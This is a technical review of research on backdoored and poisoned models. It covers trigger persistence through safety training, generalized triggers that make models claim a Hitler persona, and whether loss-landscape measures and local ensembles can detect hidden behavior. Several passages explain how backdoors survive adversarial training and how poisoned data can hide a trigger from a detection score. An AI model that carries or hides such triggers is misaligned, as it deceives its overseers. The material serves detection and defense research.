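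The behavior a trigger sets off may rely on parts of the model that many backdoors share. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many individual features. They found five features that shifted strongly in at least two of three separately trained backdoors, then tested them on other backdoors. One of these had a trigger that flipped sentiment labels. Suppressing one feature reduced the trigger's success by 96%, and amplifying another produced the same wrong labels on 89% of clean prompts. Once that second feature is amplified, the weights between it and the output can therefore produce the behavior without the trigger.

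### When clean training removes a backdoor

The best-known result on backdoor persistence is from *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to summaries by Souly and colleagues and by Bullwinkel and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned Claude models to behave badly when a trigger appeared, then applied standard safety training. The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. They were more persistent in larger models and in models that used a hidden chain of thought (written reasoning that the user doesn't see).

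With the gate, the backdoor should survive safety training that contains no trigger, even if the model has no tendency to protect it. The gate doesn't explain why model size or hidden reasoning should affect whether the backdoor survives. Larger models might keep the backdoor more separate from ordinary computation, but these results don't test that.

Adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce the bad behavior and trains the model not to respond to them, made the backdoors harder to detect. The gate illustrates one possible reason. If c starts at 2 and b at 5, and the search finds the partial trigger (1.5, 1.5), gradient descent with a small learning rate corrects the output mainly by shrinking t and raising c, because the output is more sensitive to them than to b. Training stops making progress once the gate has effectively closed on (1.5, 1.5). At that point the partial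 trigger no longer exposes the backdoor, but the gate still adds about 3.6 on the full trigger (2, 2), down from 10.

Souly and colleagues found that backdoors persisted less completely during pretraining. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with poisoned text until a trigger made it switch from English to German almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The trigger gradually became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned and clean examples. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The two versions had scored almost equally just after poisoning, so those scores did not reflect the differences in the weights that affected persistence.

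In a related run, the trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. A single weakly constrained direction would decay exponentially instead. Many directions with very different curvatures could produce something closer to a logarithm, though the researchers didn't measure curvature. The model also quickly stopped responding to phrases that resembled the trigger. If clean training weakens the gate a little everywhere, these phrases should fail before the exact trigger does, because they open the gate less.

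Later stages of training can remove more. Souly and colleagues report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. They cite earlier work in which backdoors that produced gibberish persisted through this stage, while most backdoors that unlocked harmful answers did not. This difference may arise because post-training usually includes examples of refusing harmful requests, which exercise the weights that control refusal even without the trigger. Souly and colleagues caution that these experiments used smaller models and supervised fine-tuning, while Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors persisted in larger models trained with reinforcement learning.

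The outcome also depends on how the backdoor was installed and how strongly later training changes the weights. *TARE* (2026) applied the fine-tuning procedure from BackdoorBench, a standard test framework, to two sets of backdoored networks. Afterward, the trigger still worked 1.5% of the time on average in the framework's own networks and 36.9% in the paper's. Another defense trains the backdoored network to imitate a "teacher", a copy that has first been fine-tuned on clean data. This defense removed the backdoor in 13 of 14 cases when the teacher had lost its own backdoor, and in none of 14 when the teacher's learning rate was too low to remove it. The amount of clean data was the controlling variable. These results are consistent with a backdoor that disappears when shared weights move far enough. However, the clean images in *TARE*'s vision experiments were the same ones the attacker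 had mislabeled, now with correct labels, so an independent clean set might give different numbers.

### Triggers that arise by generalization

Betley and colleagues introduced the term *inductive backdoor* in a 2025 paper on what they call weird generalization. In one of their experiments, as Mahmoud and colleagues describe it, training examples dated 2027 had Israel-related content, while examples dated 2024 to 2026 had dishes from other countries. After training, the model favored Israel on unrelated questions dated 2027, such as naming Mossad as the best intelligence agency in the world. The training data contained the trigger year but no example of this bias.

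Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The five features that controlled ordinary backdoors neither activated strongly nor reliably suppressed the bias. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specialized for Hebrew text and Israel-related content. The biased behavior therefore relies on features that ordinary text about Israel would also exercise, and only the link between the year and that behavior is new.

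In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues give an example where the prompt that triggers the behavior is missing from the data. They started with a dataset from the weird-generalization paper that contains about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all 90 with the same unusual formatting instruction. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on this data identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the formatting instruction was present. The researchers then trained ten more models with a fixed system prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which they hoped would confine the persona to roleplay.

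They tested these models with the formatting instruction present and excluded one run in which the method had failed. The models almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly every time with the training prompt. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", a prompt that had not appeared in training, some models never gave the name and others gave it in up to 90% of answers. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" produced the name at substantial rates.

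The word "roleplaying" and the instruction to adopt a character always appeared together in training, like the two always-equal inputs in the earlier linear model. A prompt with only one of them can therefore give different results in different training runs. Unless the runs ended in separate low-loss regions, this generalized trigger depends on weight directions that even the full training set does not constrain.

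Training data sometimes constrains behavior on other inputs more tightly. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different system prompt, the persona disappeared in every run and returned only for prompts very close to the one used in training. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on behavior in one domain and measured how often it appeared in that domain and in others. After a standard transformation of the two rates, the results for both Qwen and Llama models fell near the same straight line. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or training time mostly moved models along this line, so behavior outside the training domain did not vary freely. Training different layers could change the slope. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers preserved the behavior in its original domain but reduced it elsewhere.

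Later clean training can weaken a generalized trigger without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. Afterwards, it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when asked to format its reply as code, about ten times the rate without that request. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 20% insecure code instead, the rate with the code request was 22.3%. The insecure examples in the mixture reinforced the behavior throughout training, rather than only in the first stage.

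*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a way to remove some of the responsible weights directly. During fine-tuning, developers add an extra set of weights, called an adapter, meant to absorb the unwanted trait, and they remove it before deployment. The paper reports that substantially fewer prompts then elicit the trait unexpectedly. Removing the adapter also removes any link it stores between a prompt and the trait, even if clean data would never have exercised those weights.

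## What can a loss-landscape measurement on the training data reveal?

A loss-landscape measurement on the training data shows how tightly that data constrains the weights around a solution. By itself it can't show what the network does on other inputs. The argument for this limit has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Hessian's eigenvalues, the volume of nearby low-loss weights and the local learning coefficient (LLC) all come from the loss near a solution.
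2. The training loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs on the support of the training distribution.
3. So if two solutions have neighborhoods that produce the same outputs on the support, these measurements can't distinguish them.

For the two solutions A and B, the condition in the conclusion is that the weights A + δ and B + δ give the same output on every input in the support, for every small change δ. The loss is then the same at A + δ and B + δ, so its derivatives at A and B also match, as does the volume of the region around each solution where the loss is below any given level.

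In example (b), where the second input always equals the first, the training loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)²E[x₁²]. Adding any multiple of (1, −1) to the weights leaves this loss unchanged, so the landscape has exactly the same shape around (2, 0) as around (0, 2). Both solutions have the same Hessian and an LLC of ½, but on the input (1, −1) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs −2. Similarly, for the backdoor gate, the clean loss landscape is the same around b = 0 as around b = 10.

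The first premise still holds when the methods are examined in detail. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) notes that the LLC depends on the data distribution. Its estimator also penalizes distance from the solution, but the penalty is centered on whichever solution is being measured, so it can't separate A from B. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) replaces the loss with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the altered network's output probabilities are from the original's. This makes the method usable away from a minimum, but the divergence still depends only on outputs for the chosen data.

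The LLC distinguishes even fewer pairs of solutions than the Hessian does. Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates near the solution, while rescaling a single weight can change the Hessian's eigenvalues.

### Equal outputs, different neighborhoods

The main reply to this argument is that its conclusion covers fewer cases than it seems to, because two networks can give the same outputs on the support and still respond differently to small weight changes. A landscape measurement can distinguish such networks.

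Suppose the model f(x) = w₁²w₂x₁ + w₂x₂ has a target of 0 on every input. In training, x₂ is always 0 and x₁² averages 1, so the training loss is ½w₁⁴w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero.

Near (0, 3) the loss is about 4.5w₁⁴, so the LLC is ¼. The network outputs 3x₂, which is correct on the training data but wrong whenever x₂ isn't 0. Near (1, 0) the loss is about ½w₂², so the LLC is ½, and the network outputs 0 on every input. The LLC therefore distinguishes the network that makes errors off the training data from the one that doesn't, using only training data. The Hessian also distinguishes them, because it is zero at (0, 3) and has one eigenvalue of 1 at (1, 0).

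Now replace the last term with w₁x₂. Since x₂ is 0 in training, the training outputs stay the same at every setting of the weights, and so do the loss and both LLCs. But the hidden error moves to the other solution:

| Weights | LLC | Output with last term w₂x₂ | Output with last term w₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | ¼ | 3x₂ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | ½ | 0 | x₂ |

A difference in LLC shows that the training data constrains the two solutions differently, but not which of them has the hidden error, or whether either does. Solutions with the same LLC can also have different outputs. In the original model, (0, 3), (0, −3) and (0, 0) all have an LLC of ¼, and their outputs are 3x₂, −3x₂ and 0.

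The LLC does indicate which solution a Bayesian learner would favor. When two solutions have equal loss, the odds in favor of the one with the lower LLC are roughly n raised to the difference in LLC, where n is the number of training examples (*You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). With 10,000 examples and a difference of ¼, the odds are about 10 to 1, up to a constant factor. The learner would favor (0, 3) in both versions of the model, although that solution has the hidden error in only one of them.

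In a multilayer network, a weight that has no effect on the training outputs can still change how sharply the loss curves along weights in earlier layers. Suppose two hidden neurons compute h₁ = px₁ and h₂ = qx₁ + rx₂, and the output is u₁h₁ + u₂h₂. The target is x₁, and x₂ is again 0 in training. At p = u₁ = 1 and q = 0, the second neuron outputs zero on all training data, so the data does not constrain u₂. But a small change in q changes the output in proportion to u₂, so a large u₂ makes the loss curve more sharply along q. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue is 2 + u₂², which is 2 for u₂ = 0 and 102 for u₂ = 10.

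High curvature might therefore make an inspector suspicious, but the LLC would not, because it is ½ in both cases. The curvature isn't conclusive either, because the output on a general input is x₁ + u₂rx₂, and r never affects the training loss. With u₂ = 10, the Hessian is the same whether r is 1, which makes the hidden term 10x₂, or r is 0, which removes it.

### The assumption that links geometry to behavior

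Anyone who infers off-distribution behavior from these measurements has to assume that the geometry and the behavior have a common cause. Singular learning theorists propose that this cause is the algorithm the network has learned.

In discussing underspecification, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues hold that when equally good networks generalize differently, the difference comes from their internal algorithms and representations. In the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) uses the name *structural Bayesianism* for the hypothesis that the geometry of the loss landscape reflects the algorithms a model has learned. If both claims are true, researchers could in principle infer a model's algorithms from the geometry, and its behavior on new inputs from those algorithms.

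Several arguments and findings support the assumption. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that networks reach low loss by compressing their data, and that representing the process that produced the data is a good way to compress it. They also cite interpretability research that has found recognizable circuits in trained networks, some of which carry out mathematical operations. Hoogland adds that different architectures trained on the same data often learn very similar representations, which suggests that the structure comes from the data rather than from an accident of one set of weights. The bracket-judging transformers in Li and colleagues' study also fit this view, since their attention patterns on familiar strings partly predicted which rule they followed on new ones.

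There is also evidence that the LLC carries information the loss does not. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum produced networks with lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy, although most of the training losses had fallen to nearly zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, also notes that LLCs can differ between models with similar training losses. But the test images in Lau's experiment came from the same distribution as the training images, so the experiment doesn't connect the LLC to behavior on inputs from outside that distribution.

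The part about behavior is hard to dispute, because two networks that give different outputs must compute something different. The part about geometry is less secure. A network's algorithm affects the training loss only through its outputs on training inputs, and the two-weight models show that this can leave the rest of the algorithm undetermined. One could object that such small models don't have algorithms in any interesting sense, and that large networks reuse the same machinery for familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The claim about reuse is empirical, and it may hold for some hidden behaviors but not others. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues themselves expect learned programs to resemble collections of partial programs and heuristics, and say that the connection between internal structure and generalization still lacks a mathematical account.

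Hoogland's example of structure that appears in the loss landscape is a dead ReLU neuron, whose outgoing weights can vary freely, which adds degeneracy. But the LLC is the same whether the neuron is dead on every input or, like the earlier ReLU(x − 5), only on familiar ones. It is also the same whether the outgoing weight is 0 or 1,000.

Even with the assumption, it isn't clear whether a high or a low LLC should cause concern. A hidden behavior might need extra machinery, which would raise the LLC. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry instead that the intended behavior could involve many rules and exceptions while a misaligned shortcut is simpler and so has a lower LLC. But in a study they cite by Carroll and colleagues, transformers learning linear regression from examples in their input first approached a generalizing solution with a low estimated LLC, then moved to a memorizing one with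 a higher LLC.

### Inputs that are rare in training

If the inputs that expose a behavior are rare in the training data rather than absent, premise 2 no longer rules out detection, because the loss depends on the outputs for those inputs. Each quadratic direction adds ½ to the exact LLC, however slight its curvature. But researchers estimate the LLC at a finite scale, where weakly curved directions add much less than ½.

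Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the solution w*. They draw weights w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

where L is the loss and n is the sample size. The *inverse temperature* β controls how strongly the sampler avoids high loss, and the *localization strength* γ controls how close it stays to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

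the average rise in loss multiplied by nβ.

Suppose the loss along one direction is ½hz², where h is the curvature and z is the distance from the solution. The sampled values of z then follow a Gaussian with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average rise in loss is ½h/(nβh + γ). Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

½ · nβh/(nβh + γ).

A direction's contribution is close to ½ when nβh is much larger than γ and close to 0 when nβh is much smaller. With nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 and a curvature of h = 0.0001, the contribution is 0.045. A direction has this curvature if a unit step along it changes the output by 1 on one input in 10,000.

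The settings for large models can discount weak directions far more. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report that recent experiments on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model used nβ = 10 and γ = 300. The formula gives these contributions:

| Curvature h | nβ = 1,000, γ = 1 | nβ = 10, γ = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.500 | 0.385 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.016 |
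| 0.01 | 0.455 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 0.045 | 0.000002 |

The sampler may also miss the rare inputs. It computes the loss on small random batches, and the Pythia experiments ran for 100 steps, which would use 3,200 inputs with batches of 32. If the direction affects the loss on only one input in 10,000, there is a 73% chance that no such input appears in the run, in which case the direction would contribute nothing to that run's estimate.

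Chen and Murfet prove a more general result for models of sequences such as text. They break the relation between a context and its continuation into *modes*, patterns ordered by strength. A simple mode is a pair of tokens in which each occurs only with the other, and its strength is the square root of the pair's probability. Removing the weaker modes leaves a coarser distribution. Suppose that, everywhere the sampler goes, this removal changes the loss by less than B and its gradient by less than A. If the step size is constant and the samples and batches are large enough, the two LLC estimates then differ by at most about

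nβQA/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβB,

where Q limits how fast the loss changes and M limits how fast its gradient changes.

The proof uses only these limits, so the same reasoning should apply to other small changes in the data, such as changing the answers on poisoned examples. Suppose one in 10,000 examples contains the trigger, and changing the answers on those examples changes their loss by at most 10 and the gradient by at most 100. Then B = 0.001 and A = 0.01. With the Pythia settings, Q = 10 and M = 15, the LLC estimates with and without the poisoned answers differ by less than 0.09, even though only one of the datasets teaches the backdoor.

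The theorem's conditions may not hold for large models. With the Pythia settings, M, the upper bound on curvature in any direction near the solution, must be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but cite a largest eigenvalue of about 150 for a small image classifier. They suggest that moderate changes to β and γ could allow the condition to be met.

β has been described as a dial for resolution, because raising it makes the estimate depend on weaker patterns. An inspector could therefore raise β to look for rare behavior. However, nβ would have to be 9 million for a direction with h = 10⁻⁶ to contribute 0.45 at γ = 1. With β = 1/log n, the value Lau and colleagues use, this takes about 170 million examples. The sampler also tends to behave less well at some values of β, which is one reason later researchers have departed from β = 1/log n.

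Low resolution also makes the method usable on language models. The theory behind the LLC assumes that the solution is a local minimum of the expected loss, and language models probably don't satisfy this, since they haven't learned every pattern in their data. Chen and Murfet suggest that the estimates are stable anyway because the unlearned patterns barely affect them. The weights may be close to a minimum for the coarser distribution even if they aren't for the real one. The same insensitivity limits the method's ability to detect rare behavior.

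Changing how often an input appears changes the estimated LLC but not necessarily the exact LLC. To compare agents trained under different settings, Elliott and colleagues estimated every agent's LLC under the same loss. They justify this by noting that the same policies are optimal across the range of settings they consider.

### Does the estimate measure a singularity?

Singular learning theory is named after *singularities*, points where the set of best solutions isn't smooth, such as the crossing of two lines. The exact LLC describes the geometry at such a point as the allowed loss goes to zero. Vaintrob (2026), in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, argues that LLC estimates at realistic scales mostly measure something else. He had objected more briefly, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, to experiments that attribute an interesting quantity to a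 singularity without showing the connection.

His example is a network with one input, 128 hidden neurons and no biases,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ tanh(bᵢx),

which has 256 weights and learns to output 0 on every input. The inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. For such inputs, one can write f as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials of increasing degree that are uncorrelated with one another. The average squared output is then the sum of the squared coefficients. These coefficients shrink quickly as the degree rises, so the high-degree terms contribute almost nothing to the loss.

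With n training examples, a term much smaller than 1/n has almost no effect on the estimate. Each larger term can add at most about ½, so the estimate depends on how many terms are above that size. Vaintrob reasoned that the estimate should therefore grow as the square of log n, and a sampling experiment matched this prediction. He calculated that the exact coefficient is 64 and concluded that an estimate would approach that value only with an astronomically large dataset. On his account, the estimate at any realistic dataset size reflects the gradual narrowing of the low-loss valley rather than the singularity at its center.

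The most direct reply came from Gerraty, a doctoral student at the University of Melbourne who works on singular learning theory. He pointed out that the exact coefficient in the example is far below 64, and Vaintrob accepted the correction. A volume count shows how far below. Suppose every |bᵢ| is less than r. The coefficient of f on x^(2k+1) is then at most about r^(2k+1). Choosing r = ε^(1/(4i+2)) makes all the terms from k = i onward small enough to keep the loss near ε, and the first i terms need one extra condition each. The resulting volume shrinks as ε to the power

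(128 + i² + i)/(4i + 2),

which is smallest at i = 11, where it is about 5.7. The exact coefficient can't be higher than that.

Vaintrob maintains that the correction doesn't affect his main point, but it does weaken the example. If the estimate grows as the square of log n, a limit 11 times lower requires a logarithm about 3.4 times smaller. That could mean a feasible 10⁷ examples instead of 10²⁴. Gerraty also notes that in two-layer linear networks, and in some ReLU networks, the exact coefficient doesn't grow with the network's width. The amount of data needed to approach it may not grow with width either, so the argument doesn't apply to every architecture.

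Despite his criticism of the method, Vaintrob accepts that the estimator measures the size of the low-loss region at a chosen scale and that this size is relevant to generalization. He also accepts the singular account for very small models and some highly symmetric ones, and thinks singularities may matter in localized parts of larger networks. Chen and Murfet's theorem implies, as Vaintrob argues, that an estimate leaves out fine detail, but they still interpret the result as the geometry of the loss landscape for a coarser data distribution.

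Which interpretation is right matters little for detecting hidden behavior, because both describe the loss on the training data. The criticism matters more for inferring a network's algorithm from the geometry of its loss landscape. Hoogland's proposal, in its most ambitious form, is that programs inside a network correspond to singularities in that landscape. But if an estimate is mostly a sum over many weakly constrained directions, two networks may have different estimates only because of that sum and still run much the same program.

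### Claims about new distributions

Hoogland claims only that singular learning theory "solves" (his quotation marks) the problem of generalization within the training distribution for Bayesian learners. With enough data, such a learner's expected error exceeds the best possible by about λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of training examples. A coefficient of 50 and a million examples give an excess of 0.00005. *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* denies that the theory explains generalization in neural networks at all. The excess λ/n is an average over inputs like those in training, so it puts no limit on the error elsewhere.

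For small changes in the data, Hoogland proposes *susceptibilities*. A susceptibility is the first-order rate at which some average property of the model changes as a fraction s of the training distribution is replaced with new data. The average is over weights near the solution, as in LLC estimation. For large changes, he only hopes that computing higher-order terms in s might be enough. He notes that physicists seldom need to go far beyond the second order, and "maybe we're lucky like that here."

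A single unconstrained direction shows when this hope is reasonable. Suppose the original data leaves a weight free, and the new data gives it a curvature of 1 around a value that lies a distance d from its current one. The average weight then moves toward the new value by

d · nβs/(nβs + γ).

This power series in s converges only when s is less than γ/(nβ). With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, adding more terms doesn't help once new data makes up more than 0.1% of the total. With the Pythia settings, the series converges even if the new data replaces all of the old, but only because the localization holds the weights so tightly that the average weight moves just 3% of the way to its new value.

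Susceptibilities predict how a model would change if its training data changed, and Hoogland reports good results on experiments that retrain models on altered datasets. But someone inspecting a finished network for hidden behavior needs to know what it already does. Computing a susceptibility for a new kind of input also requires examples of that input, so the measurement no longer uses the training data alone.

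## Does adding a test input or a second dataset make the hidden behavior visible?

Adding a test input can show that the training data leaves the network's output on that input undetermined, and adding a second dataset can show which parts of the network matter on that dataset. Both methods work only for inputs that someone supplies. An inspector who already has the input that triggers the hidden behavior could run the network on it, so these methods are useful only if they provide information that the output doesn't.

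### Local ensembles

Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, set out to warn users when many different predictions would fit the training data equally well. The expensive way to check this is to train many networks with different seeds and compare their predictions. A *local ensemble* replaces them with slightly altered copies of one trained network. The method has four steps:

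1. Find the m eigenvectors of the training-loss Hessian with the largest eigenvalues.
2. For a new input x′, compute g, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights.
3. Subtract the components of g along those m eigenvectors.
4. Report the length of what remains, the *extrapolation score*.

After step 3, only the part of g in the nearly flat directions is left. Let P be the matrix that projects onto those directions, so that the score is ‖Pg‖. Suppose we make copies of the network and, for each one, draw a random vector z whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance ε, then add only Pz to the weights. The copies have almost the same training loss as the original. To first order, their predictions at x′ change by g·Pz, which equals Pg·z and has variance ε‖Pg‖². The standard deviation of the predictions is therefore √ε times the score.

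In the earlier linear examples, g is the input itself. In example (a), the top eigenvector is (1, 0). Removing that component from the input (1, 3) leaves (0, 3), so the score is 3, and nudges with a standard deviation of 0.1 give the predictions a standard deviation of 0.3. The input (1, 0) scores 0. In example (b), the top eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2. The input (1, −1) is orthogonal to it, so its score is its full length, √2, while (1, 1) scores 0.

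The score shows whether the flat directions affect the network's output on some other input, which the Hessian alone cannot show. Symmetry directions are also flat, but they add nothing to the score because g has no component along them on any input.

### Choosing the cutoff

The right cutoff in example (a) is m = 1. With m = 0, the familiar input (1, 0) scores 1, which is a false alarm. With m = 2, every input scores 0, including (1, 3). Madras and colleagues recommend the smallest m for which the training loss is nearly flat in the remaining directions.

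Kempkes, Spiegelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting underdetermination in parameterized quantum circuits*, note that the cutoff is easy to choose when a clear gap separates large and small eigenvalues. They applied the method to small quantum models, in one case removing 5 directions from a circuit with 14 parameters. In ordinary networks the eigenvalues tend to shrink smoothly and roughly exponentially, so any cutoff is partly arbitrary. The cutoff determines whether a weakly exercised direction counts as free or fixed.

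Memory also limits m, because each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has weights. Madras and colleagues computed 3,000 eigenvectors for an image classifier with 1.37 million weights. These eigenvectors contain about 4 billion numbers but remove only 0.2% of the directions. Madras and colleagues report that a larger m might have improved some of their results.

### The Laplace approximation

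The *Laplace approximation*, an older way to estimate uncertainty, treats the trained weights as the peak of a Gaussian distribution that is wider where the loss is flatter. It gives the variance of a prediction as

Σⱼ (ξⱼ·g)² / (λⱼ + α),

where ξⱼ is an eigenvector of the Hessian, λⱼ is its eigenvalue, and α expresses how tightly we expect the weights to cluster before seeing any data. The squared extrapolation score is a sum of the same terms (ξⱼ·g)², but only over the flat directions and with equal weights.

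Without α, the terms with tiny eigenvalues become enormous and the formula breaks down. Madras and colleagues argue that these terms are also informative, because a large component of g along a direction with a tiny eigenvalue is a sign that the prediction is undetermined.

The two methods nearly agree when α is small. Multiplying the Laplace variance by α gives each term the weight α/(λⱼ + α), which is 1 when λⱼ is zero and otherwise approaches 0 as α shrinks. In example (a), with a curvature of 1 along w₁ and α = 0.01, the Laplace variance at (1, 3) is about 901. Multiplying it by α gives 9.01, close to the squared score of 9.

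The Laplace approximation also includes uncertainty along constrained directions, which local ensembles leave out. Along the free directions, the data don't determine the size of the spread in either method. It depends on α in the Laplace approximation and on ε in local ensembles.

### Tests of the score

Madras and colleagues first checked whether the score matches the disagreement among separately trained networks. They trained 20 networks on each of four tabular datasets, varying only the random seed. For each test input, they compared the average score with the standard deviation of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 on a wine-quality dataset, 0.76 on the Boston and Abalone datasets, and 0.50 on a diabetes dataset, where the networks disagreed about ten times as much.

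Kempkes and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 for 20 quantum circuits that classified irises. They note that independently trained models may lie in separate low-loss regions. The score does not measure any disagreement between such regions.

In a toy regression by Madras and colleagues, the target was sin 4x plus noise, and the training inputs lay between −1 and 0 or between 1 and 2. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For one network, removing two eigenvectors gave an AUC above 0.9, and removing ten worked best. The separately trained networks disagreed most below −1 and above 2, and less between 0 and 1, which makes that gap in the training data harder to detect.

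The next experiment generalized example (b). The researchers added features to the tabular data, each a weighted average of two existing ones, so that different combinations of weights could fit the training data equally well. At test time they sometimes drew the new features independently, which broke this relation. The score detected these inputs better than three methods based on the distance to the nearest familiar example. It remained fairly reliable when noise made the relation inexact.

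The results were much less consistent on photographs of celebrities. Madras and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an annotator had labeled a face "male" or "attractive", using only images where that label agreed with a second attribute. In one task, every man in the training images wore eyeglasses and no woman did. On test images that broke the pattern, the classifiers were wrong 90% to 98% of the time. The table gives the AUC of three scores for detecting those images.

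| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensemble, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |
| Local ensemble, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Classifier's lack of confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |

The second version replaces the prediction gradient with the loss gradient. Since the correct label is unknown, it computes a score for each possible label and takes the lowest.

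Neither version worked on all four tasks. On the first task, the prediction version mostly ranked the images backwards. Choosing the better version for each task gives respectable results, but an inspector would have to know the answer already to make that choice. The loss version also closely tracked the classifier's lack of confidence, which takes much less computation to measure. Madras and colleagues suggest that some of the networks were too far from a minimum, since their Hessians had sizable negative eigenvalues.

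Another difficulty is that the score contains no information about which rule training is biased toward. It measures how far a prediction could move while the model still fits the data. The error rates suggest that this bias is strong, because a classifier that is wrong on 98% of these images is almost always following the glasses, even though another rule fitted equally well.

Images with high scores were useful training data. The experiments started with 20 labeled images of digits or clothing and added ten per round from a random pool of 500. Adding the images that scored highest under the loss version produced lower error rates than adding random ones, and the advantage grew in later rounds.

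### Later versions of the method

Researchers have since applied local ensembles in other fields and to larger networks. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues, 2021) used them on a network with about a thousand weights that recognizes phases of matter. It also used the same Hessian to compute *influence functions*, which estimate how a prediction would change if one training example were removed.

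*Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score* (Miani, Beretta and Hauberg, 2024) reduces the memory requirement by compressing each eigenvector as it is computed. The compression uses a random projection that approximately preserves lengths, so the size of the compressed vectors grows only logarithmically with the number of weights. The method also drops the Hessian's second term, which depends on the network's errors. The resulting matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and for squared error it matches the Hessian of the behavioral loss introduced earlier.

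The tested networks had 15,000 to 200 million weights. One trained on clothing images detected digits with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.80 for the original method given the same memory. But a small network trained on digits detected clothing with an AUC of only 0.26, while an ensemble of separately trained networks reached 0.94. A crude version of the Laplace approximation also reached 0.94, so examining only one network doesn't by itself explain the failure. For the largest network, the researchers left eight kinds of image out of training, and the AUC ranged from 0.83 for volcanoes to 0.37 for odometers.

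Miani's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, turns the same projection into a probability distribution over weights, with equal variance in every free direction and none in the others. This distribution is an exact Bayesian posterior under assumptions that Miani calls "arguably extreme". The thesis also extends the idea from small steps to curved surfaces of weights that all give the same training outputs. The Laplace approximation is known to fit the training data poorly, which the thesis attributes to random steps that leave these surfaces.

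In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) measure the curvature of the loss on the new inputs instead of looking for flat directions of the training loss. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 203 on familiar images, 1,228 on somewhat different ones and 3,417 on very different ones. Their detector, FOLD, computes curvature with respect to the features in the last layer, which takes little longer than running the network. They report that it improved the average AUC by 1.63% over earlier methods.

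An input can have high curvature even when the training data determines its prediction. With squared error and a perfect fit, the total curvature on an input is ‖g‖², while the extrapolation score counts only the part of g in directions that the training data leaves flat. In example (a), the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a curvature of 1, but the data determines the prediction only for (1, 0). FOLD's results show that unfamiliar images tend to have higher curvature, which is useful for detecting them, but they don't show that the network's behavior on those images depends on unconstrained directions.

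### The score on a backdoor

The earlier backdoor gate, b·ReLU(t·x − c), shows what an inspector could learn from a local ensemble. Suppose b = 10, t = (1, 1) and c = 3. Clean data does not constrain any of these four weights. On the triggered input (2, 2), the gradient with respect to (b, t₁, t₂, c) is (1, 20, 20, −10), which has length just over 30. An inspector who computes the Hessian on clean data and then tests this input gets a local-ensemble score of at least 30.

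The score would be the same if b were −10, although the gate would then push the output in the opposite direction. If b were 0, the gate would have no effect, but it would still add 1 to the score, because the data doesn't prevent b from changing. A high score therefore shows that the clean data doesn't determine the output, but not what the output is or whether it is harmful. Running the network on (2, 2) shows what the output is for that input.

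Even this warning can disappear when the Hessian includes the poisoned examples. Suppose 1% of the training data is copies of (2, 2), the network fits them perfectly, and g is held fixed. The gradient on (2, 2) then lies along an eigenvector with a curvature of 0.01 × 901, or about 9. If that is above the cutoff for constrained directions, the backdoor is as strong as before, but the score on the trigger is 0 because the training data now determines the network's output there.

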